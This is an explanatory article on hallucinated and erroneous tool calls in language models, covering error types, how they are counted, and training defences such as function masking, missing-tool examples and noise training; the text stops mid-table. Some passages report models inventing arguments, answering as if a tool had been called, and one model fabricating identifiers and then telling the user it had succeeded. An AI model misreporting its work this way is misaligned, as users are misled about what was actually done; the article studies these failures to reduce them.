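# Defences against hallucinated and erroneous tool calls in language models

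## How a tool call is made and how it goes wrong

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot look up today's weather, query a database or send an email on its own, so developers connect it to tools, which are external functions such as a search engine or a booking system. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request made of a tool name and arguments, and a program then runs the tool. Because the model generates this request in the same way as any other text, it can name tools that do not exist or fill in arguments that nobody supplied. Researchers call these errors tool hallucinations, by analogy with the false statements that models sometimes produce in prose. They can do more damage than a false sentence, since a bad call may delete a record or issue a refund before anyone has read it. Defences range from changes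 in how developers train the model to checks that ordinary software makes before a call runs.

### One weather query from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, uses a question about the weather in Paris as an example. The user types the question into an application, which sends it to the model with a tool list giving the name, description and schema of each tool available at that moment. A schema formally describes which arguments a tool accepts and their types. Here the list holds one tool, `get_weather`. One version of its schema requires a `location`, given as text, and `units`, which must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". All of this enters the model's input as text and takes up room there. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, because accuracy is better with a short list.

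The model must now decide whether the question needs a tool and, if so, which one. It then writes the call, with the name `get_weather`, "Paris" for the location and "celsius" for the units. The call has no effect in the outside world until the application reads it, finds its code for that name, and runs that code with the arguments. When the weather service returns a result, say 25 °C, the application sends the model a second request containing everything from the first plus the call and its result. The model then either answers the user or makes another call. A long task may repeat this loop dozens of times.

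### Planner and executor

The planner decides that a question needs a tool, such as a weather lookup, and the executor turns that decision into a well-formed call and runs it. The two need not be separate programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct pattern, in which a single model writes structured calls and a controller passes them to the tools. Here the planner is only a stage in the model's output, often a few sentences of reasoning before the call. In the widely used ReAct loop, the model cycles through a thought, an action and an observation, so it sees the result of each step before planning the next.

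*Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* (2024) splits the work among three models. A planner writes a short rationale and names the component that should act next, a caller writes the tool call, and a summarizer writes the final answer. In other systems, the planner writes every step before anything runs. Hu, Zhong and colleagues call this design decoupled planning and execution in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026). *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares full planning with step-by-step planning. Its full-plan agent writes the whole list of steps and, if execution fails, receives the error and replans up to eight times. The step-by-step agent writes one step and reads the result before writing the next.

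The split between planner and executor hardly matters for the Paris query, but it matters when the user asks for the driest day this week. The planner may write "get the seven-day forecast for Paris" although the tool list offers only current weather. No tool can carry out that step. The executor can report this, invent a `get_forecast` tool, or call `get_weather` and present today's reading as a forecast. In the last case the call is well formed, and the mistake is in the plan.

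The choice of which model plans and which executes can greatly affect results. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16 pairings of four models as planner and executor on five benchmarks. On software-repair tasks, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points above a mix of the two single-model teams at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored about 8 points below that baseline. These scores measure only finished tasks, so we can't tell from them how many failures began with a bad plan that the executor followed.

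### Four ways to break the call

Later work most often builds on the classification by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*. They distinguish errors in selecting a tool (type and timing) from errors in using it (format and content).

| Type | What goes wrong | The weather query, broken this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tool type | The tool does not exist, or has nothing to do with the task | The model calls `get_forecast`, which is not on the list, or a currency converter, which is |
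| Tool timing | The model repeats a call with the same input and the same output | The model gets 25 °C for Paris and then asks for Paris again |
| Tool format | The call breaks the schema: invalid structure, a wrong argument name, a missing argument, a wrong data type | The model writes `city` where the schema has `location`, or leaves `units` out |
| Tool content | An argument's value has no basis in the user's request | The user asks "What's the weather?" and the model fills in New York |

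The New York case comes from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, which warns developers that a model may guess a missing location. According to Anthropic, its Opus models are much more likely to notice a missing value and ask for it, while its Sonnet models may infer one. The guess passes every formal test because the tool exists and the argument is text, as the schema requires. The service then returns accurate weather for New York.

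A few lines of code can catch format errors by comparing a call with its schema, but detecting irrelevant tools and invented values requires some understanding of the request. Xu and colleagues therefore used simple rules to find structural faults and another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether a tool fitted the task and whether each value came from the user. The judge's instructions distinguish values only the user can supply, such as a flight number, from values a model may fairly infer, such as a search keyword. Human annotators agreed with the verdicts in 92.7% of 150 sampled cases. That is good enough for comparing methods, though differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

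Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, draw the boundary more widely to include "tool bypass", in which the model produces an output as if it had used a tool but makes no call. For example, a model might write "18 °C in Paris" without looking up the temperature.

### Hallucinated calls, erroneous calls and false answers

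A hallucinated call is a call to a tool that does not exist or does not fit the task, or one with invented arguments. An erroneous call is any call that fails or does the wrong thing, whether or not the model invented something. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the model correctly requests the weather in San Francisco, but the weather service is down and the call returns an HTTP 500 error. Training against hallucination would not have prevented this error. A hallucinated call can also return the right answer by luck, for example when the model guesses a location that happens to be the user's own city. Still, the two categories overlap heavily. Xu and colleagues count some calls as hallucinated that are only erroneous under these definitions, such as those with a missing bracket, so their hallucination rates are higher than a narrower count would give.

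An early specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, classified unknown tools and invalid arguments as protocol errors, and failures of the underlying service as execution errors. Newer MCP documentation for TypeScript developers sorts errors by who can fix them, so an invalid-argument error should go back to the model with a message describing the fix.

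A correct call can still lead to a false answer. For example, a weather service returns 25 °C, but the model tells the user 15 °C or adds that it will rain in the evening, which was not in any tool's output. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a dataset of such errors. It covers contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions of something the user needed, and offers to do something no available tool can do, such as booking a table. Checks on the call cannot catch any of these errors.

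Hallucinated calls also produce false answers. In a case from Xu and colleagues, a user asked a Llama 3.1 model to download the translated document "for the job in the project" but gave no identifiers. The model made up "project123" and "job123", the test environment returned text describing a successful retrieval, and the model told the user that it had found both. After training with Relign, the method from the same paper, the model gave up on the task and turned to the user instead.

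### Counting hallucinated calls

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated calls divided by the total number of calls. Xu and colleagues compute it for each task and then average over tasks, which can give a different result from pooling the calls from all tasks. If one task has a single call, which is hallucinated, and another has ten calls, one of them hallucinated, the task rates are 100% and 10%, and their average is 55%. Pooling the calls gives 2 out of 11, or 18%. Two papers can therefore report quite different rates for the same behaviour.

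A task with no calls has no ratio, and Xu and colleagues assign it a rate of zero, so a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models a web search tool and a set of questions about people, places and other entities. When free to choose, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters never searched, and its answers scored 0.70. When the researchers forced it to search every time, it scored 0.83. Searching only where it helped, which nobody can know in advance, would have given 0.88 with calls on about half the questions. Judged by hallucination rate alone, the version that never searched would look like the best of the three.

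Evaluations therefore need to measure task success as well as the rate. Task success is not enough on its own either, because an automatic grader may accept an answer that relies on an invented identifier. Xu and colleagues subtract such cases from the pass rate to get what they call the reliable pass rate. Their Llama 3.1 baseline had a pass rate of 82.6% but a reliable pass rate of 65.3%, so roughly one in five successes depended on a hallucinated call.

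Benchmark results also depend on the mix of tasks. Abstention, which means making no call because no available tool fits or needed information is missing, is right for some requests and wrong for others. In the same paper's benchmark, 610 of the 958 tasks are unsolvable by design, so a cautious model will look better there than on a test in which every request has a matching tool.

### Why models lean on one cue, and how training can discourage it

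A tool's name, description and schema usually all indicate the same tool, so a model can do well in training by relying on any one of them, then make mistakes when that one changes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name. Four recent strong models then picked a wrong or unavailable tool in 19.6% to 31.4% of cases, up from 3.9% to 8.6%. In another test, the researchers removed the tool list and sampled ten answers per query. On average, 61% to 78% of the answers named the same tool, depending on the model, so the models were biased towards particular tools before seeing which were available. For the weather query, this bias means writing `get_weather` when the list has `fetch_conditions` instead.

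Ordinary dropout addresses a related problem, a neural network's reliance on particular units. At each training step it sets a random share *p* of a layer's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*), which keeps the average signal the same. Because any unit may be missing, the network learns to spread information over many of them. After training, all units stay on. Healy and colleagues use dropout in a small network that detects hallucinated calls. With 512 hidden units and *p* = 0.1, each training step sets about 51 of them to zero. Ordinary dropout does not hide a tool name from a language model, however. The name affects thousands of activations, and the model can probably still identify it after losing a tenth of them.

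Input dropout randomly hides part of the input during training, for instance by replacing a tool's name with a meaningless string. Suppose the tool list has ten entries and training hides the names in 30% of examples. A model that relies only on names will be right in the 70% of examples that show them and, by chance, in a tenth of the rest, or 73% overall. A model that reads the descriptions can be right every time if they are clear. Since training rewards accuracy, it now favours reading the descriptions, which had no advantage when the names were always visible.

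Noise training uses corrupted inputs, such as misspelled queries, misleading tool names, altered descriptions or lists with irrelevant tools added. If the 30% of examples carry false names, the model that follows names picks the wrong tool in all of them, and its accuracy falls to 70%. The penalty is slightly larger than under input dropout, and the model learns that a cue may be wrong rather than missing. Because names are often informative, a model trained by either method to discount them may do worse on a tool with a clear name and a vague description. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gain outweighs this risk.

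### Three ways of training on calls

Dropout and noise change what the model sees in training. The training method determines what it learns from each example.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired output. The model is given the Paris question and the tool list, and training raises the probability of each token of the correct call. This teaches format and routine well, but Hu and colleagues note that fixed examples often give too little guidance on how to explore and how to recover from errors.

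Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Its most common form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If a user asks "What's the weather?", the better answer might be to ask which city they mean, and the worse one to call the weather tool for New York, which the user never mentioned.

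Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from the scores of its own answers. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes the above-average answers more likely. If all the sampled tool calls score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

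### Where a defence can act

Training is the earliest point at which a developer can defend against bad tool calls. It changes the model's behaviour before deployment and adds no delay to the call, but the developer has to guess what kinds of tools and requests the model will have to handle.

The next chance to stop an error is during generation. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given format. If the format includes the names on the tool list, the model cannot write a name that isn't there, such as `get_forecast`. It can still write "New York" when that is the wrong value, because the text is valid. Other methods intervene on the model's internal activations during generation. If there is a separate planner, the system can also check its output and reject an impossible step before the executor tries to turn it into a call.

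Before executing a tool call, the application can run a pre-execution check, which tests the call against known facts, such as whether a file exists or an identifier appears in the database. This is useful for catching coding agents' calls to missing files and functions. These checks are easiest to add for tools that run in the developer's own application. For tools on its own servers, Anthropic normally runs the call and returns the result directly, so the developer has no chance to check the call first.

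When a tool call fails, the application can return the error to the model and let it try again. Anthropic says that if a call is missing its location, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. This retry depends on an error message, and the call for New York does not produce one. Even an immediate correction comes too late if the call has lasting effects, such as a payment to an invented account number that turns out to belong to someone.

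## Dropout: hiding names, tools and observations during training

Names are the most obvious part of a tool list for input dropout to hide. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) hid tool and argument names while training a family of small models for phones and other personal devices. This is an early result, and better models have long since replaced these ones, but Qi and colleagues found that strong models in 2026 still make mistakes when tools are renamed.

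The Hammer work began with the uneven scores of xLAM-7B, a tool-calling model from Salesforce. It scored 79.4 on a common test of tool calls, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), but only 57.5 on another benchmark, Nexus Raven. Lin, Wen and colleagues blamed naming conventions. A model that has learned `fetch_data` as a database query may call any tool with that name, even one that fetches data from an external service. It may give `timeout` as a number of seconds because that worked in training, even if the new tool expects text such as "10s". To test this explanation, they replaced the names in the Seal-Tools benchmark with random strings and left the descriptions unchanged. The score of a smaller xLAM model fell sharply, while Hammer's fell much less.

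### How function masking works

Hammer's training data come from a public set of about 60,000 examples, each with a request, a tool list and the correct calls. Function masking changes an example in four steps:

1. Every tool name in the list becomes a random string.
2. Every argument name becomes a random string too.
3. Default values, which a tool uses when a call leaves an argument out, become random and move into the argument's description.
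4. The correct answer receives the new strings in place of the old names.

One published example asks, "What are the current weather conditions in Sydney?" After masking, the model sees four tools.

| Name after masking | Description | What the arguments describe |
|---|---|---|
| `LxOm64zLyg` | Hourly weather forecast for given coordinates | Latitude, longitude |
| `WoDdNSe7e7K5` | Weather updates for a given city | Name of the city (`LzZsvxUC`) |
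| `CBrCNmwOERb` | Hourly weather forecast for a given location | Name of the location |
| `1YTQVXkwLY` | Air quality forecast for a given location | Latitude, longitude, number of hours |

The correct answer is a call to `WoDdNSe7e7K5` with `LzZsvxUC` set to "Sydney". The first and last tools need coordinates, which the user did not give. The third would accept "Sydney" and return a forecast, so the model can rule it out only by reading the descriptions, which distinguish weather updates from an hourly forecast.

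The example doesn't quite follow step 3, because the defaults still have their own field, with London as the default city. Step 4 is essential because if the answer kept the tool's original name, the example would teach the model to call a tool that is not on the list.

Masking works by making memorised names useless. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If weather questions always go with `get_weather`, the model can reach a low loss on the name without using the tool list. If masking replaces that name with `WoDdNSe7e7K5`, the model has to copy a string from the list, because a random guess at twelve letters and digits would be right about once in 3 × 10²¹ tries. If it copies one of the four at random, the correct name has a probability of 1/4 and the loss is ln 4, about 1.39. The model has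 to use the descriptions to reduce the loss further.

In principle, masking teaches a model to choose tools by their descriptions and copy their names from the list. The copying should reduce calls to tools that do not exist, but Lin, Wen and colleagues did not count those calls separately, so their results don't confirm this.

### Removing the correct tool

Fine-tuning on the original examples made the model better at choosing among tools but worse at detecting when none of them fitted. Lin, Wen and colleagues therefore took 7,500 examples from the training set, deleted the correct tools from each example's tool list and replaced the answer with an empty list, which means "no call".

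This method teaches abstention without new requests or human labels, but it can produce wrong labels. If `WoDdNSe7e7K5` is removed from the Sydney example, the model could still reasonably answer by calling the hourly forecast for a named location, but an automatic rule would mark the empty list as correct. It is unclear how often this happens in the 7,500 examples.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2024) used missing tools much more heavily. They gathered 977 tools, trained on 900 and kept 77 for testing. For each request that needed a tool, they sampled a short tool list. In 4,664 training examples the list contained the right tool, and in 3,114 it did not, so the correct response was to make no call.

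The researchers then tested their 13-billion-parameter model, ToolDEER-13B, on the 77 new tools. It abstained in 88.0% of the cases where no tool fitted and was right in 91.5% of the cases where one did. ToolAlpaca-13B, an earlier tool-use model, was right in 90.3% of the cases where a tool fitted but abstained in only 2.7% of the others. The comparison somewhat overstates ToolDEER's advantage, because ToolAlpaca could abstain only by calling a dummy tool that the researchers had added to its prompt, a convention that was new to it. The ablations also leave out the most useful control, the same model trained without any missing-tool examples.

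The other tools on the list also mattered. Gui and colleagues grouped tools by the similarity of their descriptions and compared ways of filling the list. When they drew the tools from different groups, the model did very well on tools it had seen in training and less well on new ones. Lists of similar tools had the opposite effect. A weather tool is easy to pick out from a currency converter and a calendar, but among three other weather tools the model has to notice small differences in the descriptions. The best results came from a mixture of random, similar and dissimilar lists in the ratio 2:1:2.

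### How much to hide

Lin, Wen and colleagues ran two ablations on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, varying one factor at a time, and published the results as charts.

In the first experiment, they varied the share of masked examples. They trained the model for one pass through the Seal-Tools training data, then tested it on Seal-Tools and on a different benchmark, API-Bank. Heavy masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved the results on API-Bank. This fits the explanation above, since memorised names are useful only while the tools stay the same. But with only one pass, the experiment can't show whether a model trained with heavy masking would catch up on Seal-Tools with more training.

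The second ablation kept the total at 10,000 examples and varied the share with the correct tool removed. As the share rose, the model abstained more reliably when no tool fitted, but its calls became less accurate when one did. The best overall score came at about 10%, so the researchers used 7,500 extra examples for a set of 60,000. They warn that another model or dataset may need a different share.

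The 10% figure also depends on how the benchmark weights missed and unwanted calls. Among requests that went beyond the model's own knowledge, Gui and colleagues used 40% missing-tool examples, the same share as in their test set. A developer whose users often ask for things that no tool can do would probably want more than 10%. For an agent that can issue refunds, an unwanted call may do far more harm than a missed one, which an average of the two scores does not reflect.

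### What Hammer gained and lost

In September 2024, Hammer-7B scored 83.92 overall on BFCL, close behind the best versions of GPT-4 and ahead of xLAM-7B at 79.41. When no tool fitted the request, however, Hammer-7B abstained in only 72.87% of cases and xLAM-7B in 79.76%, despite the 7,500 examples that should have prevented hallucinated calls.

Hammer-7B builds on Qwen2, while xLAM-7B builds on DeepSeek-Coder. Lin, Wen and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek-Coder, which allows a closer comparison with xLAM-7B.

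| Test | xLAM-7B | Hammer's method on DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Hammer-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL overall, judged without running the calls | 75.22 | 79.09 | 80.06 |
| Abstains when no tool fits | 79.76 | 67.14 | 72.87 |
| Makes a call when a tool fits | 80.49 | 100.00 | 92.68 |
| Average on five other test sets, tool and arguments (F1) | 67.65 | 74.94 | 76.21 |

The gap in abstention widens when the base model is the same. Hammer's method led to hallucinated calls on 33% of the requests that no tool fitted, against 20% for xLAM. The similarly large difference in the third row rests on very few cases. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/41, which suggests it holds 41 requests, so 80.49 and 100 would be only eight requests apart.

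Results on the other test sets are also uneven. The score rose from 57.50 to 83.35 on Nexus Raven and from 76.87 to 93.20 on Seal-Tools, but fell by four to six points on the two parts of API-Bank. With a smaller DeepSeek model of 1.3 billion parameters, the average across the five sets rose from 66.77 to 70.91, but abstention fell from 61.21% to 57.93% and the overall BFCL score dropped by about a point.

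This evidence doesn't show that masking caused the weaker abstention. xLAM's training also included preference training, and Hammer changed both the names and the share of missing-tool examples. Hammer-7B abstained more often than the plain Qwen2-7B it started from, which did so in only 61.31% of these cases. The choice of 10% may explain part of the shortfall, because the researchers picked it for the best overall score, which depends mostly on calling accuracy.

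Before this training, DeepSeek-Coder-7B abstained in 99.51% of the cases without a suitable tool, but only because it could hardly write a valid call. Its average accuracy on requests that needed a call was 1.6%.

### Later tests of masking

*ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also compares models trained with and without masking, but it masks part of the training data for a different component, the scorer. One model, the caller, writes tool calls, and the scorer rates each piece of a call as it appears, first the tool name and then each argument. The system keeps only the best-scoring pieces. With a caller of 1.5 billion parameters, the average BFCL score was 82.79 without a scorer, 84.90 with a scorer trained without masking and 85.61 with one trained with masking. Most of the gain came from having a scorer, and masking added 0.71 points. Even that may overstate the effect of masking,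 since it also made the dataset four to five times larger.

Other researchers have hidden names only at test time, to measure how much a model depends on them. The agent in *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) fixes software projects that fail to compile. It repaired 74.0% of them on the first attempt with the full text of its tool list, 73.5% when generic labels such as `tool_A` replaced the tool names, and 63.4% when the keywords in the descriptions were masked instead. A model that ignored the names would therefore have lost little here.

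*Live API-Bench* (2025) reports the opposite for some tools. When each name was replaced with "func" and a number, three agents did slightly worse on one dataset and failed badly on two others. The names in those two probably carried information that the descriptions lacked. A model trained with masking might do badly on such tools. Lin, Wen and colleagues tested Hammer with names hidden but not with poor descriptions, so their results don't show how large the risk is.

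The training method also affects how much a model relies on tool names. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by GRPO, and tested both under changes that included random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`. Both performed worse under the changes, and the fine-tuned version relied more on memorised names. The GRPO version had a better grasp of what the tools did but was poor at recognising tasks it could not solve. A model can therefore learn to read descriptions and still call a tool when it should abstain.

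Random strings may not be the best mask, either. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested a model in a game where it had to discover how to make and use tools, and where every object had a meaningless label. With strings such as `5GOSZE6r`, the model lost track of what it was holding, tried to use objects that did not exist, and solved none of 40 games. Invented words such as `mifkand` also did harm, because the model made up a fantasy world around them. Single letters worked best. These experiments involved no training, and a model may well learn to copy long strings with practice. Still, shorter masks would be worth trying for a small model.

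*TxAgent* (2025), which describes an agent for choosing medical treatments, uses varied but meaningful names in training. A language model writes 20 versions of each tool's name, description, argument names and argument descriptions, and training draws on all of them, so no single name is worth memorising. This should avoid teaching the agent that names are useless, but it should also give the agent less reason to rely on the descriptions than meaningless names would.

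Hiding tool names from a model may help it generalise, but "masking" can also mean hiding part of the training signal, and in one experiment this led a model to invent tools. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), a student model writes its own answers, and feedback raises or lowers the probability of each token. One variant set all negative feedback to zero, so training could encourage tokens but never directly discourage them. The student still learned the task it was training on, but on τ², a benchmark of customer-service conversations, 88% of its well-formed calls (7,531 of 8,573) used names that were not on the tool list, including generic ones such as `call_tool` and `action`.

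### Hiding the image after a tool call

A model can make a correct tool call and then ignore the result. *Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in models that answer questions about images and videos. For example, a model asked about a small sign in a large photograph can call a `crop` tool to get a close-up, but it may still answer from the original photograph, where the sign is barely legible.

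During training, Reframe removes the original image with a probability of 0.5 after the first successful tool call, leaving the question, the earlier text and the cropped close-up. If the crop missed the relevant detail, the model can no longer find it in the full image. This encourages the model to crop carefully and to use the close-up. After training, the original image always stays visible.

Hiding the image for some answers complicates GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, because the question is harder to answer without the image. Suppose answers with the image average 0.8 and those without it average 0.5. An answer without the image that scores 0.6 is good for its condition, but training would discourage it because it falls below the joint average of 0.65. Yuan and colleagues therefore decide in advance which answers may lose the image and compare each answer only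 with others in the same condition.

Reframe tested whether models used their close-ups by asking 191 questions and supplying the correct crop, a random crop or a plain grey square. The original image stayed visible throughout. A model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 74.6% accuracy with the random crop and grey square. The correct crop raised this to 88.0%, removing 52.6% of the errors. For the model trained with Reframe's version of GRPO, the correct crop raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.2%, removing 69.0% of the errors.

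Across seven image benchmarks, access to tools added 3.82 points for Reframe's model and 1.97 for the one trained with ordinary GRPO. Without tools, the two scored almost the same, at 64.10 and 63.88, so there was no sign that hiding images during training had harmed ordinary vision. But Reframe's training also added rewards for accurate crops, so the larger gain from tools could come from either the rewards or the dropout.

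Yuan and colleagues also did not measure hallucinated calls. Their training penalises calls to unknown tools, but they do not report how often these occur. The image model has only one tool, so it has little opportunity to choose the wrong one. Their work is most relevant here to false answers that follow correct calls, which a model might give less often if it relied more on what its tools returned.

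### Hiding the tools an agent already favours

*TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides whole tools from an agent that analyses financial and weather data. The agent has many forecasting tools, and if one happens to work well early on, the agent tends to keep using it and never finds out whether another would be better. Liu and colleagues call this "tool-prior collapse".

Their remedy makes a tool less likely to appear the more often the agent has used it. If the agent has used a tool *n* times for a kind of task, and the least-used tool *m* times, the tool stays on the list with probability

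((1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*))^α,

where α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, a favourite with 19 uses appears only 25% of the time if the least-used tool has 4 uses. The least-used tool always appears, and so do tools that the task cannot do without.

Unlike Hammer and Reframe, TimeClaw leaves the model's weights unchanged. It hides tools only during an exploration phase, in which the agent tries several approaches to the same problem and compares their errors. It stores the lessons as text and adds them to the prompt later, when the agent can again see every tool that suits the task.

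On four kinds of task, dropout led the agent to try more of its tools early on and to rely less on the five it used most. The full TimeClaw system beat its comparison models on 27 of 30 measures, but the ablations removed the stored lessons, not the dropout, so they don't show how much dropout contributed to accuracy. Liu and colleagues didn't measure hallucinated calls either, though they could easily have done so by counting calls to tools that dropout had temporarily removed from the agent's list.

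### Ordinary neural dropout

Gui and colleagues compare their sampling of tool lists to neural dropout, which sets random activations inside the network to zero, but the two are only loosely similar. When sampling removes the correct tool from the list, the correct response changes from a call to no call, so the model learns when to abstain. Neural dropout changes neither the list nor the correct response, so it cannot teach this by itself, though it might make a model less prone to memorising tool names.

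None of the works discussed here tests ordinary neural dropout on its own as a defence against hallucinated calls. Healy and colleagues use dropout in the small network that detects such calls, not in the model that writes them. A proper test would train the same model on the same examples at several dropout rates, then count the calls to missing or unsuitable tools and the tasks completed.

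## Noise: training on corrupted tool lists and queries

Noise training can go further than Hammer's random strings and give a model false information, for instance by putting a currency converter's name on a weather tool. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried this early on, with models that are now long out of date. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used many more kinds of noise. Unexpectedly, training only on corrupted text also made its model better at handling tool failures.

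### Five levels of noise

RoTBench contains 105 requests and 568 tools. It pairs each request with a clean tool list and with corrupted lists at four levels of noise. In the corrupted lists, the tools still do the same things and their descriptions are accurate.

At the slight level, half of the tool names gain, lose or change up to a third of their characters, so `get_weather` might become `gt_weathxr`. At the medium level, half of the names are reversed or replaced with random strings. The heavy level shuffles all the names among the tools, so a tool named `get_weather` might convert currencies. Separate test cases corrupt the argument names in similar ways or add a new required argument. The union level corrupts both tools and arguments.

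GPT-4 chose the right tool for 80.0% of requests with clean lists and 58.1% at the union level. The accuracy of three university students with the same documentation fell only from 88.6% to 85.7%, so the requests were still solvable.

GPT-4 did better with reversed and random names (84.3%) than with misspelled ones (77.1%), because it tended to correct the spelling. GPT-3.5 also corrected misspelled names. In one test the list contained a tool named `predOict_aTge`, and GPT-3.5 called `predict_age`, which did not exist. Such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's tool-selection errors at the slight level and 34% of GPT-3.5's. A program that looks for an exact match will reject the corrected name.

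Including two earlier turns of the same task in the prompt as examples raised GPT-4's scores by 22.91 points on average, but it did not solve the problem, because the scores also varied more from one noise level to another.

Newer small models have the same weakness. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) applied RoTBench's noise to several of them. With slight noise, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool for 37.1% of requests, down from 58.1%, although the tool descriptions had not changed. The paper's remedy generates new tool names from the descriptions and leaves the model unchanged.

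### RoTTuning

Ye and colleagues changed the model instead. Their method, RoTTuning, has four phases:

1. Query expansion: GPT-4 writes new requests modelled on the 105 in the benchmark. After a filter removes near-duplicates, 4,077 remain.
2. Trajectory generation: GPT-4 works through these requests with clean tool lists, in up to nine turns each. Every turn becomes a training example, which gives 12,247.
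3. Environment augmentation: corrupted copies join the clean examples, with 3,000 each at the slight, medium and heavy levels and 1,500 at the union level. The total rises to 22,747.
4. Generalizability training: supervised fine-tuning on all these examples turns Llama 2 7B into a new model, RoTLLaMA. It uses LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

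The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the model's first call had the right tool, arguments and values.

| Noise level | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B, trained without noise | RoTLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.0 | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Slight | 35.7 | 31.9 | 36.2 |
| Medium | 46.2 | 30.5 | 34.3 |
| Heavy | 25.2 | 10.5 | 28.1 |
| Union | 30.5 | 12.4 | 28.6 |

Ye and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.10 points, but they compare against a model that had neither the noise nor LoRA. The two Llama columns differ only in the noisy examples, and the average gain between them is 7.8 points. On clean lists, the model trained with noise scores 2.9 points lower, a difference of three of the 105 requests, which could easily be chance. The noisy copies also nearly doubled the training set, so some of the gain may come from longer training. But extra training alone would hardly explain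 why the model improved so much under heavy noise and not at all on clean lists.

Training on one kind of noise helped with some others. A model trained only on heavy noise chose tools more accurately at every noisy level, and its score at the medium level rose from 61.90% to 70.95%. Training on misspelled names was less useful. It helped with reversed and random names but barely with shuffled ones, where the score rose from 50.48% to 51.90%. A misspelled name still gives a clue to the right tool, so the model can keep relying on names, but with shuffled names it has to use the descriptions.

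RoTTuning also helped ToolLLaMA, a model already trained to use tools. Its accuracy in choosing the right tool rose from 43.81% to 56.19% in the union cases but fell by about a percentage point on clean lists.

Across all five levels, RoTLLaMA produced only three tool hallucinations, which here seems to mean calls to tools that do not exist. GPT-4 produced 23 and GPT-3.5 50. It is hard to attribute RoTLLaMA's low count to the noise in its training, because Ye and colleagues give no count for the Llama model trained without that noise. NexusRaven-13B-v2, which builds on a model for writing code and had no RoTTuning, produced none.

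RoTLLaMA's training covered all of these kinds of noise and used requests modelled on the benchmark's own, so its scores don't measure how well it would handle unfamiliar noise. Qi and colleagues retested five other defences with changed tool lists in 2026, but not RoTTuning.

### Equal results without noise

Later in 2024, the same group reported in *TL-Training* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) that 17% of the examples GPT-4 had generated for RoTTuning contained errors in tool calls, so RoTLLaMA had learned partly from incorrect calls.

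Their new method uses no deliberate noise. Fine-tuning skips any call that led to an error message, so the model doesn't learn to imitate such calls. It also weights the tokens that distinguish one tool name from another up to nine times as heavily as usual. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's calls, with 1 point for a correct call, −1.5 for a wrong tool and −2 for a tool that does not exist.

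The resulting model, TL-CodeLLaMA-2, was trained on only 1,217 examples. At all five noise levels, it beat RoTLLaMA or came within one request of it. On clean lists it chose the right tool more often (83.8% against 76.2%), but the two models completed the same share of calls.

This comparison doesn't prove that noise is unnecessary, since the starting models differ. RoTLLaMA builds on Llama 2, and TL-CodeLLaMA-2 builds on Code Llama, whose training involved many more exact names and formats. A fair test would add noisy copies to TL-Training's own examples and leave everything else the same. Still, a developer with limited time should probably check the training calls for errors before adding noise.

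TL-CodeLLaMA-2 was not robust to every kind of noise either. In Zhou and colleagues' broader benchmark, its accuracy fell from 0.653 on clean inputs to 0.405 on corrupted ones.

### Domain randomisation

Zhou and colleagues borrow their approach from domain randomisation, a training technique in robotics. A robot that has learned to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real floor because the friction is different. Engineers therefore vary the friction, masses, textures and sensor noise at random during training, hoping that real conditions will lie within the range the robot has already encountered.

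Zhou and colleagues apply this to tool calls by treating tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts without seeing the whole situation. The hidden state includes what the user wants, how each tool really works and whether its service is running. The agent sees only an observation, which is the conversation and the tool list. Its action is a tool call. Running the call causes a transition to a new state, and a reward measures whether the call was right. Noise can enter through the observation, the action, the transition or the reward.

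| Where noise enters | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The wording of the request or of a description | A user types "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" |
| Action | The set of tools on offer | A second tool named `AddAgenda` appears, with the wrong arguments |
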